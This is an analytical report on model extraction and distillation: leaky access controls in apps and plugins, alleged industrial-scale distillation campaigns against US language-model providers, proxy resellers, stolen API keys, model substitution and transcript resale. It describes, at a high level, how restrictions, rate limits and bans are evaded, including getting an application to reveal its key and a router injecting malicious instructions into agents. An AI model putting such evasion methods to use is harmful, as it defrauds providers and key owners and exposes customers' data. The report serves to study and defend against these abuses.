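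These figures measure poor access control and do not show that 173 models were open to copying. Many plugins returned ordinary data such as job listings or company records, and Yan and colleagues did not count how many had a model behind them. Some probably did, since four of the five email domains with the most exposed plugins belonged to companies selling GPT-based applications.

*LM-Scout* (2025) examined Android apps that give users access to a language model, often with limits on the number of questions or the permitted topics. In a manual check, 127 of 181 apps had at least one insecure restriction. The researchers then built a tool that looks for such apps and writes scripts to bypass their restrictions. Among 2,950 apps, it found 120 that allowed free, unlimited questions on any subject.

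The two results differ so much because one counts only apps in which the tool removed every restriction, and an app with one weak restriction may still have others that work. Someone trying to copy a model can use an app stripped of its restrictions to query the model at the developer's expense, while the model's provider sees traffic from a legitimate customer.

Companies that run models on their own servers make similar mistakes. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) sampled 384 public services running Ollama, a program for hosting language models, and found that text-generation endpoints responded in 57% of cases. Fewer than 3% returned embeddings. People mostly use Ollama to run open models, which nobody needs to extract, so the greater risk is to companies that have adapted a model with private data. Strangers could also use the servers' computing power.

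An exposed key can let outsiders query a model, just as an open endpoint does. MathGPT was an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write code for solving mathematical problems and then ran the code. MITRE records a case in which a user got the application to display its GPT-3 key, which he could have used to exhaust its query budget. Other exposed systems let outsiders copy the model file itself, which is direct theft rather than extraction. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 badly protected registries, which companies use to store packaged software, and the packages they downloaded contained 1,453 different models.

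### Weaknesses and repairs

| Weakness | Documented case | What it gives away | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in metadata | Spam scores in email headers (OpenCVE) | A score for each message, enough to train a copy | Remove scores from anything outsiders receive |
| Verbose error messages | Bounced emails with the score header attached (Proofpoint) | The same scores, to senders who are not customers | Check recipients before delivery; return generic errors |
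| Verbose logs | **No documented case** | Possibly inputs, scores and model names | Record less and restrict who can read the logs |
| Free use with weak restrictions | 120 Android apps (*LM-Scout*) | Unlimited answers at the developer's expense | Enforce limits on the server, for each verified account |
| Free trials with no limit at all | **No documented case** | Answers at no cost | Cap each trial and check for repeat sign-ups |
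| Unauthenticated endpoints | 141 plugin APIs (Yan and colleagues); Ollama servers (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*) | The service's answers, which sometimes come from a model | Check credentials on every request; shut down unused endpoints |
| Shared or exposed keys | MathGPT's GPT-3 key (MITRE); eight plugin tokens (Yan and colleagues) | The key owner's query budget | Keep keys where users and the model cannot read them; cap spending; replace keys regularly |

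Most of these repairs are routine and cheap. Scores are the main exception, because some customers need them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, propose adding a measured amount of noise only to the scores sent to suspicious accounts. So far they have tested this only in the laboratory.

None of the repairs in the table would have protected the translation services, which returned only what their customers had asked for. A provider can limit that kind of copying only by restricting how much each customer can collect or by altering the answers it returns.

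### How common the weaknesses are, and whether criminals use them

Demonstrations cannot show how common a weakness is, because researchers choose products they expect to break and rarely give conference talks about failed attempts. The Proofpoint case shows that one email filter leaked useful scores in 2019, but not how many others did. The studies that counted products are more informative, but each covered only one part of the market, and the plugin store has since closed. The plugin, Android and Ollama studies counted exposed products, but nobody in them went on to train a copy, so it is unknown how many of those products would have yielded a good one.

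How well the repairs work on live products is even less certain. In their review of 120 studies of language-model services, Zhou and colleagues found that researchers had tested defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they had tested attacks. An outsider can attack a product by becoming a customer, but usually needs the owner's help to test a defence on it.

The tests also provide little evidence about criminal use. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of MITRE's case record, classifies the Proofpoint attack as an exercise. The code has been public since September 2019, but the 77 stars on Ecosyste.ms' *Proof-Pudding* page don't show who used it, just as ART's download count doesn't show who used ART. A spammer who had copied a filter would have good reason to keep it secret, and the emails that got through would look like any other spam the filter had missed.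 The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that criminals don't do this.

There is better evidence that criminals use exposed AI systems for purposes other than extracting models. According to MITRE, researchers investigating Ray, software that spreads AI workloads over many computers, found clusters that accepted jobs from anyone who could reach them. The clusters held companies' working models and data, and keys for OpenAI and other services. Intruders had already gained access, and the traces they left were programs for mining cryptocurrency.

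As their real-world precedent, Wallace and colleagues cite Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's Bing, a competitor, used browser toolbars to copy Google's search results. Microsoft denied it.

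## Case reports of extraction from large language model services

Since early 2025, US developers of language models have made accusations similar to the one Google made against Bing in 2011. They say that competitors, most of them Chinese, trained models on their models' answers. Nearly all the published numbers come from the accusers, and Anthropic has published the most. The US government began making its own formal accusations in April 2026.

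### From early 2025 to the first figures

The dispute began with R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* traces the accusations to that month, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, raised them publicly. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has also been calling attention to distillation since early 2025.

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported attacks on their models. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In a disclosure to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to access US models, according to Just Security. In Wildeford's summary, OpenAI said Chinese actors were trying to recreate its entire training process, which would go well beyond collecting answers.

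Anthropic gave the most detail. Of the 16 million exchanges it reported that month, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, two other Chinese developers, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that had first prompted the dispute. MiniMax targeted coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also targeted data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these answers to teach its own models to steer away from such subjects.

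In a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of industrial-scale campaigns to distil US models, CNAS reports.

Two months later, Anthropic wrote to senators and White House officials about Alibaba, the e-commerce and technology group that develops the Qwen models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic alleged nearly 29 million exchanges and nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April and June. Anthropic had not previously named a Chinese company of that size.

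### The reports of September 2026

The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five. It counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It said that Alibaba had used the transcripts to help train three versions of Qwen, and that when Anthropic banned one large pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

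Moonshot and DeepSeek collected part of their material from their own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same to selected customers who reached its models through other companies' coding tools. Customers therefore unknowingly sent Anthropic confidential information. One of them, an IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency, exposed live credentials for a government database.

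Zhipu collected reasoning traces and also tried to improve its models' hacking skills before releasing GLM 5.3. For the hacking work, it mainly targeted another US company's model and used Claude to grade the answers. Xiaomi replayed its own users' coding sessions through Claude to make training data. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, and Anthropic accused MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic gave no totals for either company.

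In a joint advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product.

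On 30 September, OpenAI also reported a campaign against its reasoning models. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the company first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it observed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation. It blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity and said it was unclear whether the rest was related.

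Some of the campaigns in these reports recovered reasoning traces that the provider had meant to hide.

The table gives the accusers' own figures. A dash means that there is no figure or name to report.

| Reporter | Accused party | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Capability sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 (Lawfare) | – | – | 100,000 queries | – | – |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | – | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
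| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | – | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | – | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Coding, tool use |
| Anthropic, June 2026 (Constantin) | Alibaba | April–June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | Nearly 25,000 | Software engineering, agents |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
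| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 over ten days | Reasoning traces |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | – | Reasoning traces |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | Reasoning traces, cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Training data from coding sessions |
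| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Six companies | Since late 2024 | "Millions" | – | Reasoning, coding, agents, writing and others |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (Johnson) | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 1–28 July 2026 | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July | 4,000 users, later 15,000 | Hidden reasoning |

### Why the totals can't be added or ranked

The periods in the table range from two days to nearly two years, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, for example, but Anthropic counted Moonshot's exchanges over three months and DeepSeek's over 14 days. That is about 250,000 exchanges a day for Moonshot and 860,000 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's figure can't be reliably scaled up to three months, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the two weeks were typical.

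The two Alibaba totals overlap in May and June, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, gives the June figure as 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, which averages about 690,000 a day. The total of 151 million between May and July averages about 1.6 million a day. Alibaba may have expanded its campaign over the summer, or Anthropic may have traced more accounts to it after writing the letter. Anthropic doesn't reconcile the figures. It does say that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It must therefore have divided the traffic among the three companies somehow, but outsiders can't tell how accurately.

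Anthropic doesn't define an exchange in its accounts of these campaigns either. A coding agent may go back to the model dozens of times during one task, so a million exchanges could be a million answered questions or tens of thousands of completed tasks. Many exchanges also yield nothing useful. One lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent more than 12,000 trial requests, most of which failed, before starting a larger campaign.

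Other exchanges were supporting work, such as cleaning harvested answers. Anthropic says this cleaning made up most of Zhipu's three million exchanges in ten days of June, but it counted only 770,609, about a quarter, passing through Zhipu's cleaning software in that time. These figures are hard to reconcile. There may be a simple explanation, such as a second stage of cleaning, but Anthropic doesn't give one.

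OpenAI's count of 16,000 prompts is not directly comparable with Anthropic's count of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba. OpenAI counted only prompts that fitted a particular extraction pattern on two days, while Anthropic's totals cover everything it attributed to a campaign.

Activity per account also differed. OpenAI's 4,000 users averaged four suspicious prompts each over the two days. At Alibaba's peak, just over 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. A strict daily cap could have slowed Alibaba, but it would not have affected users who sent four prompts.

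### How the accusers identified the culprits

A provider can detect that someone is harvesting its answers much more easily than it can identify the person responsible. Anthropic said in February that it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It also reported that accounts in the DeepSeek campaign had synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, and that metadata led to specific researchers. In the Moonshot campaign, it said, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

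If that description is accurate, it is strong evidence of a link to Moonshot, because an unrelated customer would have little reason to leave traces of the company's senior staff in its requests. The match wouldn't prove that the company had approved the work, though 3.4 million exchanges would be unusually many for a private project.

But Anthropic has published none of the underlying records, so readers have to take the attribution on trust. For a network of deceptive dating apps in its September report, Anthropic lists web domains, a network address and the names of the apps, so that other companies can search their own records for them. It lists nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns, and it doesn't name the shell company that it says MiniMax used, although reporters could use the name to look up who registered it. There are good reasons to withhold such details, since many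 of the addresses would belong to proxy services with other customers, and copiers could use a published list to see what to change.

OpenAI disclosed even less. Johnson notes that its statement cited no technical evidence or reasoning for blaming Moonshot, and that the company declined to share more "for security reasons". Outside researchers had told OpenAI about a similar vulnerability in August, which makes it more credible that the attack worked but doesn't help identify who carried it out.

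Anthropic compared MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product roadmap. It said that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It also said that most of Xiaomi's activity began just as a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending. Outsiders can check the roadmap and the trial dates, but they can't check the traffic without the logs. AI companies also release models so often that some coincidences in timing are inevitable.

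The accusation that Moonshot and DeepSeek served Claude's answers as their own is easier to test. A customer who had saved answers from those weeks could run them through a classifier like the one in *Invisible Traces*, which identifies a model from its ordinary answers. The result could mislead, because a model trained on Claude's answers may also sound like Claude. Where the company has published its model's weights, it would help to compare the saved answers with answers from that model running on an independent server.

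Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies all accuse Moonshot. Their agreement is some evidence against the company, but they may not have worked independently. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories and with the authorities, and Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation that led to the advisory. Some of the accusations may therefore rest on the same logs.

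I would not dismiss the attributions on that account.

Anthropic would be reckless to accuse a company as large as Alibaba before US senators on weak evidence, so there is some reason to think the logs support its claims. But this doesn't replace an independent examination of the logs.

### Dates in the joint advisory that don't fit

The US agencies could in principle add evidence that no company has, such as intercepted communications. But the parts of their advisory that readers can check contain mistakes.

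The NSA, CISA and FBI state that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. DeepSeek could not have collected answers from public versions of these three models by mid-2025.

The list fits the original versions of DeepSeek's models even less well. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after R1.

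An innocent explanation is that the agencies also meant the updated R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 and the further versions of V3 it released later that year. Most of the list would then make sense, and only the end date would be wrong. But the list would be of little use for judging the original R1, whose quality and apparent cheapness started the dispute. It would also give little support to the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the V3 technical report, which is older than nearly all the models on the list.

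Other entries are also imprecise. Moonshot's alleged sources include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released under a permissive licence for anyone to download, so using its answers is no sign of misuse. MiniMax's alleged sources include Claude Code, which is a programming tool, not a model.

The advisory also says that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Anthropic runs Fable 5 and is best placed to confirm this, but its own report does not. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed targeted its Opus-class models, and that only one distillation case involved the Fable or Mythos class. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may have had other sources, or Moonshot may have bought Fable transcripts from someone else.

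None of this shows that DeepSeek or Moonshot is innocent. The advisory is good evidence of what the US government believes, but much weaker evidence of which answers were used to train which model.

### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

The Chinese embassy called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. When the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July, China again rejected the claim and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

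Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, written for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when they wrote. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who said that distillation was a widely used technique and that the US wanted to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was among those accused in September.

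Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment in July, but two of its employees spoke publicly. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, gave the fuller reply, which the Chinese reporter 李 (2026) covers in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. On 21 July, Huang denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its improvement to original design work. He described a new attention mechanism, better connections between the model's layers, and a training method that he said made 20 trillion tokens as useful as 40 trillion.

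Even if all of that is true, it does not settle the matter, because a better design helps a model learn more from its data, and the accusation is about where some of that data came from. Huang was also responding to rumours, as Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the official accusation about Fable 5 a day later.

Randy Xian, another Moonshot employee, responded sarcastically to that accusation. He wrote that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its basic training must have started long before July. It is a weaker argument against the narrower claim that Moonshot used Fable's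 answers in the last stage of training, which can be short. It also assumes that Moonshot had no access to Fable before 1 July.

### How much the copies owe to other companies' answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI argue that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is central to these companies' work. Piyush Sharma, who runs an AI security company, reasoned similarly about Alibaba when he told CyberScoop that, given the volume, "the goal was clearly replication". Scale is good evidence of how much a company wanted the answers, but not of how much the answers helped, because a company can spend heavily on something that makes little difference.

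Anthropic's better argument is that, in its own experiments, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and similar skills with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Public experiments support this, and Alibaba's reported total is nearly 190 times the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller model. So the campaigns were large enough to matter, assuming a fair share of the exchanges were usable.

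Extracted exchanges may not account for most of a model's quality. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of useful text, they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 1.5% of the 20 trillion that Huang mentioned for training a large model. This percentage understates their value, since a company would use such text in the final stages of training, where each token has a larger effect. But most of the model's knowledge would still have to come from the other 98.5%.

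Dean Ball leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, one of the accusers. In July he criticized K3 because he thought freely available models would reduce the returns on frontier research, but by 李's account he conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance. His opinion deserves more weight than the same remark from Moonshot because an OpenAI executive has an incentive to say the opposite. However, it concerns only one model, and he had no more access to K3's training data than anyone else outside Moonshot.

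Kratsios raised a different doubt in April, arguing that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as providers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company that depends on a rival's answers would fall behind once it lost access to them. CNAS, by contrast, argues that each generation of models that Chinese developers distil secures lasting gains, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. It points to MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If copied skills help a company build its next model, the company will keep those skills even if providers later cut off its access.

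An exchange count, if accurate, shows that the provider answered that many requests and that its access controls failed to stop them in time. It doesn't show how many answers the copier kept, whether it trained a released model on them, or how that model would have performed without them. Only the accused companies could compare performance with and without the answers, and they have no reason to publish the result.

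If the attributions are right, there is therefore good evidence that US models' answers improved some Chinese models, but the public evidence is not strong enough to call those answers the "critical core" of Chinese AI development.

### The argument over the word "theft"

Kratsios described Moonshot's alleged conduct as "stealing proprietary US technology", and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it a "heist". Shen reports that several AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless", complained that the government had not justified them, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

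The critics who object to calling this theft have a point. Nobody in these reports took a file of weights, and Anthropic still has everything it had before. The copier obtained a large number of answers, which the provider sells to other customers every day, and the usual complaint about that is breach of contract.

Their objection doesn't address how the copiers gained access. Anthropic says that the proxy services behind these campaigns open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and use keys stolen from legitimate customers. Those acts are fraud or theft, whoever owns the answers. They also have victims besides Anthropic, including the owners of the stolen cards and keys. How far Alibaba or Moonshot shares the blame depends on what it knew about the services it was paying.

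## Evidence on the trade in accounts, proxies and transcripts

The proxy services that Anthropic and the US agencies blame for large copying campaigns also have ordinary customers. In China, where Anthropic doesn't sell its models, people call them "transfer stations" (中转站). A customer points a coding tool at the service's server instead of the provider's, pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and gets answers from a US model without needing a foreign phone number or bank card. The services usually charge far less than the official price. How they can do so depends on where they get their accounts and, possibly, on what they do with their customers' conversations.

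### Who sells what to whom

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, is the fullest public account of the trade. It draws partly on informal conversations, so it is better evidence of how the business works than of its size. Merchants at the top of the chain register or buy accounts in bulk, while other sellers there supply foreign phone numbers and payment cards. The proxy service pools the accounts and spreads its customers' requests across them. Its customers include developers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers, who repackage the access for individuals on the shopping site Taobao. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain. If a provider bans one pool of accounts, the merchants and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours.

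Setting up a proxy service is cheap. One operator put the cost at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (a few hundred dollars), according to *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 services, 11 of which ran on free, open-source programs, mainly One API and its offshoot New API, which also have legitimate uses. An occupant of one Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

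Some of the accounts use false identities. Cloud companies give new customers free credit, and someone who signs up under many names can collect it many times. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examined a service called Poison Claude, which said on its website that it added accounts with bonus credit to its pool and routed customers' requests through them. Okta has a commercial interest because it sells protection against fraudulent sign-ups, but this description comes from the seller. Okta also found over 105,000 suspected bot attempts, from only 251 network addresses, to sign up with one AI video company that offered a free trial.

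Other accounts are real subscriptions shared among several people. Heavy use costs far less on a flat monthly plan than at per-token prices, so an operator can divide one $200 Claude plan among customers and give each an hourly allowance. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies similarly cut the cost of their campaigns by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. Operators can also buy accounts opened with stolen cards, which may cost them almost nothing. Qian had difficulty verifying how much of the supply comes from card fraud.

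A proxy service can buy access to a model from companies other than the model's developer. Anthropic said in February that the networks it had found spread their traffic over its own API and other companies' cloud platforms so that no single ban would stop them. Aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one account, add another layer between provider and user. OpenRouter is a well-known legitimate example, but the US agencies say copiers also use aggregators that automatically obscure user metadata. A foreign subsidiary can also add a layer between provider and user. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, people familiar with the matter said the Chinese finance company Ant gave employees Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity.

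Some operators avoid paying for access by using free chatbots. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding tools into an API. They started with 76 hand-checked projects, searched GitHub for similar ones, and traced 1,588 routes to 64 services. On 19.1% of the routes, the software could select or rotate accounts, which lets an operator combine several free allowances. Another project, reported by the software company Vercel, turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot into a coding assistant. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

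### What access costs

The published prices vary widely, but all are far below the official prices. The last column uses an assumed exchange rate of seven yuan to the dollar.

| Source | Offer | Approximate share of the official price |
|---|---|---|
| Qian | Usual price of 1 yuan per dollar of tokens | 14% |
| Okta | Poison Claude's token prices | 5–15%, by the seller's account |
| Lenhard | $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan | 2% |

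*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) reports the cheapest offer, a 425-yuan package that works out to 0.13 yuan, or about two cents, per dollar of usage. The article instead describes it as 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent, which would make it more expensive than buying from Anthropic. Lenhard, a software engineer who first encountered the problem while working on an AI gateway, tracked 49 proxy services and found that the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8%. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who summarized the findings, Lenhard's main source was a Chinese forum thread in which operators discussed their methods.

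Qian argues that prices this low depend partly on selling customers' conversations, and reports that several Chinese developers described resale as the real profit and cheap access as a way to attract customers. Low prices alone don't prove this, because an operator who gets $100 of bonus credit for free and sells it at 10% of its face value makes $10 without keeping any transcripts. Operators can also offer similar discounts by using stolen cards and keys or by secretly replacing an expensive model with a cheap one.

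### Stolen keys

Anyone who holds an API key can run up charges on its owner's account. Security companies call the hijacking of AI accounts "LLMjacking". In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026), a member of Okta's threat-intelligence team, describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage he had not authorized, and an organization whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. These two cases show how much a hijacked account can cost its owner, but not how often hijacking happens.

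Most documented uses of stolen keys are unrelated to extraction. In September, Anthropic reported that suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters had stolen a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of stealing customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service and reselling access, along with software for making images that the service was supposed to block.

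According to Anthropic, stolen keys enter the proxy trade, so copiers could send queries through them. A company's key is more useful to a copier than a new account because the company may already have a generous rate limit and a long record of heavy use. Anthropic doesn't say what proportion of the copying traffic came through stolen keys.

### Following one query

Suppose a programmer in Shenzhen asks her coding tool to find a bug in her employer's billing software. The tool sends her question and the relevant files to a proxy service, along with a key the service issued to her. The service checks her balance, chooses an account from its pool, replaces her key with that account's credentials and forwards the request to the model provider. The provider runs the model, charges the pooled account and returns the answer through the proxy.

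| Party | What it sees | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Her request and the answer | Which account and model produced the answer, and who kept a copy |
| Proxy service | The full request and answer, her network address and her payment | What later intermediaries do with the text |
| Cloud platform or aggregator, if the service uses one | The request, the answer and the proxy service's account | The programmer's identity |
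| Provider | The request, the answer, the pooled account and the proxy service's address | The programmer's identity, unless the text reveals it |

Every party in the table can log the exchange. Ordinary web encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the text only between one party and the next. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the intermediary has the full request and answer as readable text. If the programmer bought her access from a small reseller who buys from a larger one, both resellers can keep a copy.

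Logs from coding tools are particularly useful for training. A tool may call the model many times during one task, so the proxy service's record can include the original bug, the failed attempts, the test results and the version that finally worked. Someone copying the model would otherwise have to invent such tasks and check the answers.

Many people may be using what the provider sees as one account. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source gateways of the kind that proxy services run, connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none tied each customer to a separate credential with the provider. Anthropic found an example of a shared account while investigating a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands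 of messages with Claude in a few days. One of those customers had spent about an hour on the grant application.

Bans and rate limits are imprecise measures against such an account. A ban cuts off everyone who shares it, including people whose only offence was buying cheap access, and the copier can return through another account. Each account also mixes the copier's requests with other users' requests, which makes the repetition that would reveal a copying campaign harder to notice.

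### When the answer comes from another model

A programmer who buys access to a model through an unofficial service can't easily tell whether she is getting the model she paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a paper mostly by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, looked for these services, which it calls shadow APIs, in code published with academic papers. It examined 92 projects that called language models, all from two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 used at least one shadow API. A GitHub search for the addresses of those services led to 17 services, which appeared in 187 papers.

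They then bought access to eight models from each of three popular services and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly, while the versions sold under that name scored about 37%. LLMmap, the identification tool described earlier, matched 11 of the 24 purchased models to a different model from the one advertised. The models that two services sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model.

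When the researchers tested LLMmap on services they had built, it wrongly flagged an honest one in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%, so the 11 mismatches are unlikely to all be mistakes. But not all of them are evidence of cheating. In four, the closest match was a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. The sample was also small and included no Claude models. Qian describes the audit as covering all 17 services, but the researchers tested answers from only three.

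Substitution is a problem for copiers too, since a developer who buys "Claude" answers from a dishonest service may be training on the output of a cheaper model. Anyone who buys old transcripts has even less chance to check which model produced them, because LLMmap has to send the model its own queries.

Some intermediaries attack their customers' software or misuse their credentials, which is worse than swapping models. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 such services. Nine (about 2%) inserted malicious instructions for the customer's software to carry out, and 18 (about 4%) misused credentials that passed through them. Both shares are small, but a coding tool that runs commands automatically could do serious damage after a single malicious answer.

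### The market in transcripts

A proxy service that keeps its logs can sell the same exchange twice, first to the customer and then to someone who wants training data. In May 2026, Qian wrote that Chinese developers believed some operators did this, but that systematic resale "remains unverified". Collections of unclear origin, containing reasoning attributed to Claude Opus 4.6, were circulating on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Anyone with a Claude account could have made them, so they don't prove that proxy operators resell logs.

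China's Ministry of State Security provided more direct support on 8 June, when it warned that some transfer stations secretly kept users' data and sold it to model developers for training, according to 凤凰网. I give this warning a good deal of weight. Beijing has dismissed American accusations of distillation, so the ministry had no obvious reason to make Chinese developers look like buyers of this data. But the article's account gives no names, quantities or prices, and doesn't specify that the data came from US models.

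In September Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought conversations with Claude from data vendors and included them in its training pipeline. The conversations came from people who had used Claude through other companies' apps and routing services, which recorded the conversations and sold them. Anthropic was probably well placed to know this, since SenseTime had used Claude to write the pipeline. But Anthropic didn't name the vendors or say how many conversations SenseTime bought, what it paid, or which models it trained on them.

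A provider would find bought transcripts difficult to detect. The buyer sends no queries, so it has no accounts to ban and is limited by its budget rather than by rate limits. The original requests came from many people doing their own work, so they lack the repetition that makes a copying campaign visible. However, the buyer can't choose the questions. A developer trying to fix a particular weakness would still have to query the target model or search a very large collection of transcripts.

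Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and offered no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had probably set up the service to collect conversations for training.

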